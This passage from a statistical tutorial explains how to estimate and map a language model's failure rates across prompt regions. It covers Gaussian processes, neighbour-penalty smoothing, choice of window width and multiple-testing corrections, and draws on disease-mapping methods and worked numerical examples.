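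2. Before testing, the log-odds at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution with mean μ and covariance k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d(x, x′)²/2ℓ²).
3. Each response is a failure with probability p(x), independently of the others once p(x) is known.

The spread s controls how much failure rates vary across the task space, and the length scale ℓ controls how quickly they can change. The log-odds of failure for two prompts a distance ℓ apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at 3ℓ.

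With 0-or-1 outcomes, the updated distribution has no exact formula, so software has to approximate it or draw samples from it. But if the measurements have normally distributed errors, the answer is exact:

posterior mean at x = μ + kᵀ(K + V)⁻¹(z − μ)

posterior variance at x = s² − kᵀ(K + V)⁻¹k.

Here z lists the measured log-odds, K contains the covariances between the tested points, k contains the covariances between x and each tested point, and V has the measurement variances on its diagonal. The uncertainty depends only on where the tester has placed the prompts and on the measurement variances, because the second formula doesn't contain z.

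With a single tested region, the formulas reduce to ordinary arithmetic. If all 50 tax prompts again lie at one point, their failure rate of 20% gives log-odds of −1.39, with a measurement variance of about 1/(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 0.125. Let μ be −2.20, a failure rate of 10%, and let s be 0.7. Failure rates then vary by about 6 percentage points around 10%, similar to shrinkage with m = 20.

At the tax prompts, smoothing leaves the log-odds at 0.49/(0.49 + 0.125), or 80%, of their measured distance from the average. The estimated failure rate is 17.5%, with a 95% interval from 10.3% to 28.2%. At a distance of ℓ from the tax prompts, the fraction falls to 0.61 × 80%, or 48%, and the estimated failure rate falls to 14.1%. The interval is wider, from 4.9% to 34.3%, because tax results are only indirect evidence about tasks that far away.

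### Predicting scores on untested mathematical skills

ACE (Active learning for Capability Evaluation), a framework from the Vector Institute in Toronto (2025), uses a Gaussian process to predict how well a language model will do on capabilities it hasn't been tested on. A strong language model first divides a subject into narrow capabilities, such as matrix inversion or Bayesian inference, and writes tasks for each. The main experiment in mathematics used 78 capabilities and 8,529 tasks, or about 109 per capability.

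The developers then embedded each capability's name, area and description, and used t-SNE to reduce the embeddings to two dimensions. All the tasks for one capability therefore had the same position, and distances were measured in two dimensions, after t-SNE had distorted them. The Gaussian process predicted a capability's average score, treating the error in that score as normally distributed.

The developers tested this on OpenAI's o3-mini. They put half of the 78 capabilities in a training set and used the rest to measure the prediction error. The Gaussian process started with the scores of two randomly chosen training capabilities and then received more, one at a time. The developers compared two ways to choose the next one:

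- the capability with the highest posterior variance
- the capability that would most reduce the average variance over all the remaining candidates

Prediction error fell by a similar amount with both rules as more capabilities were added, but the second rule reduced uncertainty faster. Results for other models were similar. In an artificial test on a wavy curve with 32 candidate points, repeated 200 times, the second rule was better at reducing both error and uncertainty. This makes sense because the most uncertain point often lies at the edge of the map, where testing it reveals little about other points.

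The ACE paper also describes a larger set of 433 capabilities and 11,800 tasks, and reports that ACE comes within 0.01 (root mean squared error, on a scale from 0 to 1) of exhaustive evaluation after testing fewer than half of the capabilities. If exhaustive evaluation means fitting the same Gaussian process to all the training scores, the later tests improved the predictions very little. That could be because the early tests were enough, or because neighbouring capabilities couldn't predict the remaining differences however many of them ACE tested.

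The individual scores suggest that some of these differences are large. On ten algebra capabilities, o3-mini's scores ranged from 0.50 for exponential and logarithmic equations to 0.97 for abstract algebra. Their standard deviation was 18 percentage points, whereas random error would be only about 4 points with 109 independent tasks per capability. A smoother that averaged across all of algebra would miss most of this variation.

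Some weaknesses are even more isolated. Within combinatorics, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.79 on recurrence relations but 0.01 on Stirling numbers of the second kind, which count the ways to divide a set into groups. The other four models in the table scored between 0.02 and 0.17 on Stirling numbers, so the low scores may reflect a real shared weakness or a fault in the tasks. Either should be investigated, but smoothing could hide it.

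The tasks are another source of uncertainty. Human reviewers checked 180 tasks from 12 capabilities and agreed with the automatic check on 91.7% of them. The automatic check had rejected 14 good tasks and accepted one bad one. The reviewers also found that many tasks for the same capability were very similar, so 109 tasks probably carry less information than 109 independent ones.

### Penalising differences between neighbouring regions

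When a map has named regions instead of individual points, the tester can draw a graph that links each region to its neighbours. The estimated rates should then stay close to the observed ones without differing too much across a link. With observed rates rⱼ, estimated rates fⱼ and nⱼ prompts in region j, the tester minimises

Σ nⱼ(fⱼ − rⱼ)² + λ Σ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all linked pairs. Setting the derivative for region j to zero gives

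fⱼ = (nⱼrⱼ + λ × sum of neighbours' estimates) / (nⱼ + λ × number of neighbours).

So each neighbour has the same effect as λ extra prompts that fail at the neighbour's estimated rate. This is like beta-binomial shrinkage, except that the extra prompts fail at the neighbours' rates instead of the overall average rate.

For example, take three regions in a row with observed failure rates of 10%, 40% and 10%. Each outer region has 100 prompts, and λ is 20. If the middle region has n prompts, its estimate b and the outer estimate a satisfy

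a = (10 + 20b) / 120

b = (0.4n + 40a) / (n + 40).

| Prompts in the middle region | Middle estimate | Outer estimates | Share of the 30-point gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.9% | 11.2% | 19% |
| 50 | 28.0% | 13.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 32.5% | 13.8% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 39.0% | 14.8% | 81% |

Every row has the same observed rates and the same λ, but smoothing removes most of the visible weakness when the middle region has only ten prompts, because the same λ smooths more where there are fewer prompts. This is sensible if the 40% rate is due to chance, but four or more failures in ten prompts would happen only 1.3% of the time if the true rate were 10%. The 95% Wilson interval for 4/10 runs from 16.8% to 68.7%, and the smoothed estimate is right at its lower end.

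With 1,000 prompts in the middle region, smoothing mainly distorts the outer regions, raising their estimated failure rates by almost half. A weak region with many test prompts can therefore make sound neighbouring regions look worse than they are.

Choosing λ means assuming how much neighbouring regions differ. At a failure rate of 10%, a single outcome has a variance of 0.09, so λ = 20 corresponds to a typical difference of √(0.09/20), or 6.7 percentage points. Under that assumption, a 30-point difference between neighbours is extremely unlikely, so the method needs a lot of data to show one.

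### The Besag-York-Mollié family

Disease maps have long used the same penalty in a Bayesian form. Riebler, Sørbye and colleagues (2016), in *An intuitive Bayesian spatial model for disease mapping that accounts for scaling*, describe the main versions. In the Besag model, the log risk of region i differs from the overall level by bᵢ, and the probability of a set of differences before seeing any data is proportional to

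exp(−(τ/2) Σ (bᵢ − bⱼ)²).

Taking the logarithm gives the squared penalty, and τ controls its strength. Given its neighbours, each bᵢ is normally distributed around their average, with variance 1/(τ × number of neighbours). For a failure map, the tester would replace the log risk with the log-odds of failure.

The Besag model assumes all the variation follows the graph. If a region has a high rate for a reason its neighbours don't share, the estimates can show a spatial pattern that isn't there. Besag, York and Mollié therefore added an independent part for each region. But it is hard to tell from the data how much variation belongs to each part, and the settings that control the two parts measure variation differently.

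Riebler and colleagues study a newer version with one setting for the total variation and another for how it is divided:

b = (1/√τ) × (√(1 − φ) × v + √φ × u).

Here v is the independent part, u is the part that neighbours share, and φ is the proportion of the variance due to u. If φ is 0, neighbours make no difference and each region's estimate shrinks towards the overall average. If φ is 1, all the variation follows the graph. The data help determine φ, so the tester needn't choose in advance between shrinkage and smoothing between neighbours. In simulations, this version performed at least as well as the older ones by the usual measures of fit.

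Riebler and colleagues also rescale u so that its typical variance is 1 on any graph. Without this step, the variance depends on the shape of the graph. With τ = 1, the typical variance in the Besag model is 0.29 for the 12 districts of one German region, 0.40 for the 12 districts of another, 0.56 for all 544 German districts and 4.78 for 3,111 American counties. The same τ therefore allows a standard deviation about three times as large across American counties as across all German districts. If u were not rescaled, a tester who divides the task space into more clusters, or links each cluster to more neighbours, could change the amount of smoothing without noticing.

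The results still depend on which clusters are linked as neighbours. The Australian Cancer Atlas's *Introduction to Spatial Models and CARBayes* warns that these models suit regular grids better than areas of very different sizes. One outback area is nearly as large as Spain and has 21 neighbours, while an area surrounded by another has only one. Clusters of prompts can be just as uneven. If a tester links each cluster to its five nearest clusters, an isolated cluster such as Swahili dialogue still gets five neighbours, even if it has little in common with them.

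### Keeping sharp edges

A squared penalty makes one large jump much more expensive than several small steps. A single jump of 30 points costs λ × 0.09, but three steps of 10 points cost only λ × 0.03. The method therefore tends to turn a sudden change into a slope. A penalty on absolute differences,

Σ nⱼ(fⱼ − rⱼ)² + λ Σ |fᵢ − fⱼ|,

charges λ × 0.3 in both cases. Statisticians call this the fused lasso or total variation penalty. It tends to produce groups of regions with exactly the same rate and sudden changes between the groups.

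A row of six regions with 100 prompts each shows the difference between the squared and absolute penalties. The squared penalty uses λ = 20. The absolute penalty uses λ = 7.5, which gives the same results as the squared penalty in the three-region example when every region has 100 prompts.

| Region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
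| Squared differences | 10.1% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 36.2% | 39.4% | 39.9% |
| Absolute differences | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

The absolute penalty leaves the boundary between regions 3 and 4 clearer, and it would suit a model that handles short contracts well but fails suddenly above a certain length. If the failure rate rises gradually with length, the penalty may show steps that don't exist.

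It also doesn't protect small weaknesses. In the three-region example with ten prompts in the middle, the same absolute penalty merges all three regions and gives them a failure rate of 11.4%. The squared penalty at least leaves the middle region at 16.9%. With the absolute penalty, the middle region remains separate only if

0.3 > λ × (1/n + 1/200).

For n = 10, λ must be below 2.9, while any value below 20 is enough for n = 100. Smoothing therefore preserves sharp edges only where there are enough prompts on both sides.

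### What each method shows in an empty area

The methods differ most in areas with no test prompts. Suppose a user asks about a task some distance from the 50 tax prompts, and all other prompts are too far away to matter. The table gives the estimated failure rate, with distances measured in bandwidths for the kernel averages and in length scales for the Gaussian process.

| Distance from tax prompts | 50 nearest prompts | Kernel average | Kernel average shrunk with m = 20 | Gaussian process (95% interval) |
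|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 17.1% | 17.5% (10.3% to 28.2%) |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 16.0% | 14.1% (4.9% to 34.3%) |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 12.5% | 10.8% (3.0% to 32.1%) |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 10.3% | 10.1% (2.8% to 30.6%) |

The nearest-neighbour estimate stays at 20% however far away the task is. A Wilson interval calculated from the 50 neighbours also stays the same, at 11.2% to 33.0%, so the map shows the same uncertainty for a task that nobody has tested as for tax law.

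The kernel average has the same problem, because the tiny weights appear in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancel. The effective number of prompts doesn't reveal this either. All 50 prompts have equal weights, so the formula gives 50 at every distance. The sum of the weights is a better warning, since it falls from 50 at the tax prompts to 0.6 at three bandwidths. A tester can leave the map blank where this sum is too small, or add the m imaginary prompts used in shrinkage:

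estimate at x = (Σ wᵢyᵢ + μm) / (Σ wᵢ + m).

As the table shows, this estimate returns to the average when the real prompts are far away.

The Gaussian process also returns to its starting average, which can make an untested area look like a tested one. At a distance of three length scales, its estimate is 10.1%, almost the same as the raw rate for mathematics. On a map that shows only the estimates, both areas would have the same colour, although mathematics has 250 prompts and the other area has none. Only the wide interval shows the difference, so the tester has to display it.

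That interval depends on the assumed spread s, because there are no nearby results to correct a wrong value. With s = 0.7, an empty area has an interval of 2.7% to 30.5%. With s = 0.1, the interval would be 8.4% to 11.9%, and the area would appear well understood. Estimating s from the rest of the map helps only if failure rates vary about as much across the untested tasks as across the tested ones.

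With a squared penalty on a graph, an empty region takes the average of its neighbours' estimates. If the middle of the three regions had no prompts, its estimate would be 10%, even if the true rate were 40%. An empty region with only one neighbour takes that neighbour's estimate, so every region in a dead-end chain of empty regions has the same estimate as the tested region where the chain starts. In the Bayesian version, the uncertainty grows along the chain, so showing the intervals helps here too. A region with no prompts and no links has no estimate unless the model includes shrinkage towards the overall average.

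If an empty region lies between neighbours with estimates of 10% and 40%, the total absolute penalty is the same for every value from 10% to 40%. The software will still return one of these values, and the map will show it as if the tester had measured it.

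## Deciding how much to smooth

Every smoothing method has a setting that controls how far each test result influences the estimates around it, such as the bandwidth of a kernel average, the number of neighbours, the length scale of a Gaussian process or the penalty on a graph. Each setting acts like the width of a window around the point being estimated. A wider window gives a steadier estimate but flattens any peak in the failure rate that is narrower than the window.

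### A small weakness in dense and sparse coverage

Suppose each prompt's position on the map is a single number, such as the length of a contract. The model fails on 10% of prompts everywhere except in a stretch of width 0.1, where it fails on 20%. The tester centres a window on this stretch and uses the 10% background rate to calculate the standard error, which shows how large an excess chance alone could produce.

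With 300 prompts in each 0.1 of width, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/300), or 1.7 points, and the excess of 10 points is 5.8 standard errors. With 20 prompts, the standard error is 6.7 points, and the same excess is 1.5 standard errors. Even if the model had no weakness there, 20 prompts would produce four or more failures 13% of the time.

Widening the window would make this weakness harder to detect. Doubling it adds 20 prompts, all outside the weakness, so the excess halves to 5 points while the standard error falls only to 4.7.

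| Window width | Average excess | Dense area: standard error | Dense area: excess in standard errors | Sparse area: standard error | Sparse area: excess in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 points | 2.4 points | 4.1 | 9.5 points | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 points | 1.7 points | 5.8 | 6.7 points | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 points | 1.2 points | 4.1 | 4.7 points | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 points | 0.9 points | 2.9 | 3.4 points | 0.7 |

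As the window widens beyond 0.1, the excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the width, but the standard error shrinks only in inverse proportion to its square root. The best window is therefore as wide as the weakness, and in the sparse area even that window is inadequate, so no other width would work there. For the excess to equal three standard errors, the tester would need 9 × 0.09/0.1², or 81, prompts inside the weakness.

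Disease maps have the same limit. Richardson's *Statistical Methodology for disease mapping* shows prostate cancer in 532 areas of Yorkshire, where the ratio of observed to expected cases ranges from below 0.5 to above 4.5 before smoothing and from 0.9 to 1.1 after it. Richardson also simulated areas with known excess risks and smoothed the results with the Besag-York-Mollié model. The method usually detected a tripled risk in areas with about five expected cases, but it needed 10 to 20 expected cases to detect a doubled risk about three times in four. If a model's background failure rate is 10%, it takes 100 to 200 prompts to reach 10 to 20 expected failures.

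### Choosing the window that predicts best

The most direct way to choose a window is to try several and see which best predicts held-out prompts. A common measure is the log loss. If the map predicts a failure probability p̂ for a prompt, the loss is

−ln p̂ if the model fails, and −ln(1 − p̂) if it succeeds.

The tester averages the log loss over the held-out prompts and chooses the window with the lowest average. Log loss is very large for confident mistakes. If a map predicts a 0% failure rate for Swahili dialogue because all ten prompts succeeded, a single failure on a held-out Swahili prompt gives an infinite loss. Adding the 20 imaginary prompts used in shrinkage raises the prediction to 6.7% and reduces the loss from that failure to 2.7.

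The tester has to hold out related prompts together, as Broadwater and Broadwater did with prompts that shared an intent. Otherwise, a narrow smoothing window can look excellent even if it predicts poorly on unrelated prompts. Suppose a test set contains five variants of each template, outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.5, and outcomes from different templates are uncorrelated. If the tester holds out one variant and predicts it from the other four, the expected squared error is 38% lower than with the overall failure rate. If the tester holds out the whole template, the four nearest prompts come from an unrelated template, and the error is 63% higher than with the overall rate.

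Ecologists often have this problem because neighbouring observations of plants and animals tend to be alike. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, found that random splits underestimate error, even for models that try to allow for the dependence. Random splits also lead researchers to choose models that are too complex, which on a failure map means windows that are too narrow. *Joint leave-group-out cross-validation in Bayesian spatial models* (2025) similarly warns against overestimating how well a model predicts.

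Held-out groups can also be too large. Roberts and colleagues warn that removing a whole block may force a model to predict for conditions it has never encountered, which exaggerates its error in familiar conditions. If a tester holds out all the Swahili prompts at once, the check measures how well results in other languages predict results in Swahili, and gives little guidance on how to smooth within Swahili. Holding out templates or intents is usually a better compromise. The right choice depends on whether users will send new variants of familiar requests or new kinds of request.

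A tester can run both random and block splits. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026), which predicts response in unobserved areas, uses the gap between the two to measure how much a model relies on nearby data. A tester can also plot prediction error against distance to the training data, a method that *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (2024) credits to Brenning. On a failure map, this plot would show how far from the tested prompts the estimates are still useful.

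The review also cites evidence that spatial structure affects the choice of settings less than it affects the estimate of accuracy. But the width of a smoothing window is probably more sensitive than most settings, because it directly controls how much the map relies on near-copies. *Performance evaluation and hyperparameter tuning of statistical and machine-learning models* (2018) recommends grouped splits both for choosing settings and for measuring accuracy. The tester should also use different prompts for these two steps, since the winning window's loss is low partly by luck.

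Even with independent data, holding out one point at a time often makes the window too narrow. The *Tutorial on kernel estimation of continuous spatial and spatiotemporal relative risk* reports this tendency and better results with a bootstrap method, which simulates many data sets from a heavily smoothed map and chooses the window that recovers that map most accurately.

The best neighbourhood may also differ between models. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked prompts by the number of failures among their 20 nearest prompts and, separately, by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had failed. For Qwen, the first ranking found 2.31 times as many hidden failures as chance, and the second found 2.40 times as many. For Gemma, the first found 1.82 times as many and the second 1.68. These differences are small, and the rankings differ in more than the number of neighbours,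 so the results are weak evidence for either choice.

### Marginal likelihood and the curve of fit against roughness

With a Bayesian model, smoothing settings can be compared by their marginal likelihood, without holding out any data. The marginal likelihood of a setting is the probability that the model assigns to the observed results before it is fitted to them. It averages over all the failure rates the model allows, so a very flexible model scores poorly because it spreads its probability over many results that didn't occur.

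For a Gaussian process with normally distributed measurement errors, its logarithm is

−½(z − μ)ᵀ(K + V)⁻¹(z − μ) − ½ ln |K + V| − (N/2) ln 2π,

where N is the number of measurements. The first term measures how well the model fits the measured log-odds z. The second contains the determinant of K + V, which is larger when the model allows measurements to vary more independently, so it penalises short length scales. The tester calculates the sum for several length scales and chooses the highest.

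In the invented test set, a tester can use the marginal likelihood to decide whether to pool tax law (10 failures in 50) with foreign-language contracts (1 in 25) or give each its own rate. If the unknown rates follow the Beta(2, 18) distribution from the section on shrinkage, the observed results are 3.2 times as probable with separate rates as with one shared rate, which is mild evidence against pooling. But if every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the ratio falls to 1.1, and the data barely distinguish the two options. The tester should therefore check how much the answer depends on these prior assumptions. The method also treats near-copies of a prompt as independent evidence unless the statistical model includes the correlation within templates.

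Scientists who reconstruct an image from blurred or indirect measurements often use a third method, which plots the fit against the roughness. In the three-region example, the observed failure rates are 10%, 40% and 10%. With 100 prompts in each region, the two parts of the squared penalty method take these values:

| Penalty λ | Estimated gap between middle and outer regions | Misfit, Σ nⱼ(fⱼ − rⱼ)² | Roughness, Σ (fᵢ − fⱼ)² |
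|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.1 points | 0.005 | 0.170 |
| 12 | 22.1 points | 0.42 | 0.097 |
| 20 | 18.8 points | 0.84 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 7.5 points | 3.4 | 0.011 |

On a larger map, the curve is often L-shaped. Up to the corner, more smoothing removes a lot of roughness and barely worsens the fit. Beyond it, more smoothing worsens the fit for little gain, so the tester chooses the λ at the corner. With only three regions, the curve bends too gradually to have an obvious corner, so it helps to compare the misfit with what chance would produce. If the observed rates were the true ones, the misfit of a new sample would average 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.42. This suggests a λ of about 12, and a λ of 20 probably smooths too much.

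Held-out loss is usually the best of these methods for a failure map, because it directly measures how well the map predicts new prompts and relies on fewer assumptions. But a map can predict well on average and still miss a small weakness. Consider an example with ten stretches of width 0.1 and 20 prompts in each, where one stretch has the 20% failure rate. Estimating each stretch separately gives a typical error of 7.0 points, while using a single rate for the whole map gives 3.7. Held-out loss would therefore tend to favour a completely flat map, which shows no sign of the weakness. With 300 prompts per stretch, the errors are 1.8 and 3.1 points, so the separate estimates are more accurate.

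### Why one window suits the dense areas

A held-out loss gives every prompt the same weight, so the areas with the most prompts largely determine the window. If half of the map has 300 prompts per 0.1 of width and the other half has 20, the dense half contributes 94% of the loss.

If the failure rate changes smoothly along one dimension, the squared bias grows with the fourth power of the window's width, and the variance is inversely proportional to density times width. The width that minimises their sum is proportional to density to the power −1/5, so the sparse half's best window is 1.7 times as wide as the dense half's. A single window chosen to minimise the average loss over all prompts is only 1.13 times as wide as the dense half's best window. Using it raises the expected squared error in the sparse half by about 25% compared with that half's own best window. The increase can be larger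 if the failure rate also changes more quickly in one half than in the other.

A criterion that gives equal weight to every part of the map can cause the opposite problem. The *Tutorial on kernel estimation of continuous spatial and spatiotemporal relative risk* maps 761 cases of a liver disease and 3,020 controls in north-east England. Kelsall and Diggle's selection method, which weights the map this way, gave a fixed bandwidth of 8.05, and the resulting map showed one broad area of raised risk over the densely populated east, with little detail inside it. A narrower fixed bandwidth would have shown more detail there but made the estimates unstable elsewhere and risked false alarms.

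An adaptive window avoids this compromise by changing width across the map. A common rule, due to Abramson, makes the bandwidth at each point inversely proportional to the square root of the density:

h(x) = h₀ / (g√f(x)),

where f(x) is the estimated density of prompts, h₀ sets the overall amount of smoothing and g is a constant that keeps the typical bandwidth near h₀. The tutorial caps the bandwidth at about five times h₀, so that isolated points don't spread over the whole map. With this rule and h₀ = 3.5, the liver disease map showed more detail in the east. It also showed a few small pockets of raised risk in the south, which the tutorial treats with caution because they are small and near the edge.

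If one area has 15 times as many prompts as another, Abramson's rule makes the bandwidth in the sparse area 3.9 times as wide. On a two-dimensional map, both windows then contain about the same number of prompts, much as they would with a fixed number of neighbours. The rule is unsuitable for an embedding with many dimensions, where a fixed number of neighbours is a better choice. In ten dimensions, the sparse window would have to contain about 50,000 times as many prompts as the dense one, so in practice it would include the whole test set.

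The width should ideally also depend on how quickly the failure rate changes. *An adaptive spatio-temporal smoothing model for estimating trends and step changes* (2014) warns that disease models which ignore local structure may smooth too much where neighbouring areas differ sharply and too little elsewhere. Lepski, Mammen and Spokoiny (1997), in *Optimal spatial adaptation to inhomogeneous smoothness*, developed a window whose width adapts to uneven smoothness. The basic idea is to widen the window at each point until the new average differs from the narrower ones by more than chance would explain.

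In the worked case, doubling the window around the weakness lowers the estimate from 20% to 15%. In the dense area, that change is 4.1 standard errors, so the method would keep the narrow window and the weakness would stay on the map. In the sparse area, it is only 1.1 standard errors, so the method would keep widening the window and the weakness would fade. The resolution of a map with adaptive windows therefore varies from place to place, and the tester should publish the window width alongside the failure rate.

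### The limit set by dimension

Even the best choice of window can't overcome a shortage of prompts in many dimensions. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out how quickly the error can shrink for any method that estimates a smooth function from n observations. If the function has s derivatives and depends on d dimensions, the best attainable squared error falls as

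n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

The formula comes from the same tradeoff between bias and variance. With a window of width h, the squared bias is proportional to h^(2s) and the variance to 1/(nh^d), because a box with sides of length h contains about nh^d of the n prompts. The two balance when h is proportional to n^(−1/(2s + d)). The table uses s = 2 and n = 1,000, with all constants and axis lengths set to 1.

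| Dimensions | Squared error | Factor by which n must grow to halve it | Window width | Prompts in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 2.8 | 0.32 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 4.8 | 0.46 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 11.3 | 0.61 | 7 |

These figures show how much harder the problem becomes with more dimensions, but they don't predict the error in a failure rate because the constants vary from problem to problem. In ten dimensions, a window covering 61% of every axis contains only seven of the 1,000 prompts, so the neighbours are few and not very close. Reducing the squared error to 0.010 would take ten million prompts. Stone also proved that the largest error anywhere on the map shrinks slightly more slowly than the average error, which matters to a user interested in one particular task.

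Prompts probably don't fill all the dimensions of their embedding. If they did, an embedding of 1,024 numbers would be useless, since under the formula a thousand prompts would reduce the squared error by less than 3%. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, yet two numbers specify any point on it. If prompts lie near a similar low-dimensional surface, the error may shrink as if d were the dimension of that surface, known as the intrinsic dimension. Broadwater and Broadwater found that neighbours in a 1,024-number embedding predicted hidden failures, which suggests that using the full dimension is too pessimistic.

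A tester can estimate the intrinsic dimension, d, by counting the prompts within a given distance of a prompt, then doubling that distance. The count should grow by a factor of about 2^d, so a fourfold increase suggests two dimensions and a thousandfold increase suggests ten. Near-duplicate prompts can distort the count at short distances. A low intrinsic dimension helps only if the failure rate varies smoothly along the surface. If one added requirement makes a prompt much harder but barely moves its embedding, the nearest prompts will still predict its failure rate poorly.

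### Sharp boundaries

The formula assumes that the failure rate varies smoothly. Suppose instead that the rate jumps from 10% to 40% once a contract exceeds a certain length. A window of width 0.2 centred 0.05 below the boundary has a quarter of its width above the boundary, so smoothing gives an estimate of 17.5% at the centre, where the true rate is 10%. Adding prompts won't correct this error unless the tester also narrows the window.

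An absolute penalty on differences, as in the fused lasso, preserves such jumps better than a squared penalty. Bayesian models can do something similar with priors that make most differences between neighbours nearly zero but allow a few large ones, as in *Locally Adaptive Smoothing with Markov Random Fields and Shrinkage Priors* (Faulkner and Minin, 2017).

Another approach is to cut the links between neighbours that differ. *Using prior information to identify boundaries in disease risk maps* (Lee, 2012) treats each link between adjacent areas as an unknown that is either 1, if the model smooths the two areas together, or 0, if a boundary separates them. These unknowns are hard to estimate because a map has more links than areas. Greater Glasgow has 271 areas and 701 links, so one set of disease counts contains little information about each link.

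Lee therefore gave each link a starting probability based on the previous year's data. The probability of keeping a link was high if the two adjacent areas had been more alike than most pairs in the region. He compared this method with ordinary smoothing in simulations with five high-risk clusters, where 74 of the 701 links crossed a true boundary. When the clusters stood out strongly, the typical error in estimated risk was 4.1% with ordinary smoothing and 3.3% with Lee's model. A version that gave every link an even chance had a similar error, 3.2%.

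That version was much worse at locating the boundaries, however. It gave a probability above one half to about 64 of the 74 true boundaries, but also to about 213 links that crossed no boundary. With the previous year's data, the model identified about 73 true boundaries and 100 false ones. So cutting links can improve the estimated rates even when most of the boundaries on the map are wrong, and readers shouldn't assume that each one is real.

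An earlier version of the model could provide the starting probabilities for a failure map, but a new version may have lost some old weaknesses and gained others. In Lee's simulations, the earlier data had a correlation of 0.95 with the new data, and he says the method would be inappropriate if the correlation were weak. On the real Glasgow data, the new results changed only 4 of the 701 probabilities by more than 0.5, so a failure map could easily keep showing old boundaries after a model update had removed them.

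Two related methods don't need earlier results. *Locally adaptive spatial smoothing using conditional autoregressive models* (2012) estimates the links from the current data, although Lee notes that it gives a single answer for each link, without a probability. *Boundary detection in disease mapping studies* (2011) places boundaries where neighbouring populations differ most. A tester could similarly cut links between prompts that differ in language, length or number of requirements, if there is good reason to expect a jump there.

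### Where the regions begin and end

On a map with named regions, the results depend on where the tester draws the borders. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. In the invented test set, suppose again that the failure rate is 60% for the 20 dose calculations and 7.5% for the other 80 medical prompts, and that half the prompts and half the failures of each kind concern children. If the tester divides the same answers by age instead of by task, still into two regions, each age group has 9 failures in 50, and the map no longer shows the weakness in dose calculations.

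The size of the regions also affects how they rank. Tax law has a higher raw failure rate (20%) than medical advice (18%). But if the tester merges tax law and foreign-language contracts into a single legal topic, that topic's failure rate is 14.7%, which is lower than the rate for medical advice.

In *Modelling spatial variation in disease risk using Gaussian Markov random field proxies*, Follestad and Rue (2003) point out that giving each region one rate creates artificial jumps at its borders, although the causes of a disease rarely change there. The results of the usual smoothing models also depend on how coarsely officials group the data. Follestad and Rue instead placed a fine grid over 544 German districts, with a median of 29 grid points per district, and estimated a smooth surface whose averages matched the district totals.

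A tester usually has an easier task because each outcome belongs to a known prompt. The tester can estimate the failure rate at each prompt, then average the estimates over any region. The map still depends on the embedding, but not on a single set of borders. If the method requires clusters, the tester can repeat it with different numbers of clusters and different random starts, then average the results. Llewellyn and colleagues averaged over different numbers of clusters. The average hides disagreements between clusterings, so it helps to report the range of estimates for each prompt as well.

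### Maps at several settings

No method of choosing a window is fully reliable, so testers should publish maps at several widths, such as the chosen width, half of it and twice it. They should choose the widths before looking at the failure rates, so that they can't pick the most striking map. They should also try a different smoothing method, since in Richardson's simulations a spatial mixture model flattened the high-risk areas less than the Besag-York-Mollié model did.

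A broad weakness in a well-covered area should stay in the same place as the window width changes. On the liver disease map, the main area of raised risk appeared with both the fixed and adaptive bandwidths. The height of a peak can change, because a window twice as wide as the weakness halves its excess. In the worked case, the excess in the dense area is at least 2.9 standard errors at all four window widths, while the excess in the sparse area never exceeds 1.5.

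A small cluster of failures that appears at only one smoothing setting is less trustworthy, but it may still be real if it is narrower than the other smoothing windows. A chance run of failures can also appear across a range of settings, because every map uses the same answers and so the maps don't independently confirm each other.

Doubling the bandwidth moves the kernel average for tax law from 19.0% to 16.3% and the one for foreign-language contracts from 7.4% to 12.8%. Tax law stays above the overall rate of 10% at both bandwidths, but contracts move from below it to above it, so we can't tell from these maps whether the model is better or worse than average on contracts.

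## Deciding which regions to flag

After estimating failure rates, a tester has to decide which regions to flag. In the invented test set, the candidates are medical advice, laboratory safety and tax law. The rule for flagging has to account for how many regions the tester examined as well as the evidence in each one.

### One test per topic

The simplest rule is to test each topic separately. The one-sided p-value is the probability that a model with a true failure rate of 10% would fail at least as many prompts as this model did. In medical advice, the model failed 18 of 100 prompts, which gives a p-value of 0.010.

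A tester who flags every p-value below 0.05 would flag all three topics. But if all eight topics had a true rate of 10%, the chance of at least one such p-value would be as high as 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With 100 topics, it could exceed 99%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among the flagged regions if the tester repeated the whole exercise many times. With M regions and a chosen rate q, the tester

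1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest
2. compares the k-th smallest with the limit kq/M
3. finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and flags that region and every region with a smaller p-value.

| Topic | Failures / prompts | p-value | Limit for q = 5% | Limit for q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 18/100 | 0.0100 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 |
| Laboratory safety | 5/15 | 0.0127 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
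| Tax law | 10/50 | 0.0245 | 0.0188 | 0.0375 |
| Mathematics | 25/250 | 0.53 | 0.0250 | 0.0500 |

The other four topics have larger p-values. At a 5% false discovery rate, the procedure flags nothing, although laboratory safety misses its limit by only 0.0002. At 10%, it flags all three topics. The 10% is an average over many repetitions, so it doesn't mean that each flagged topic has a 90% chance of being weak.

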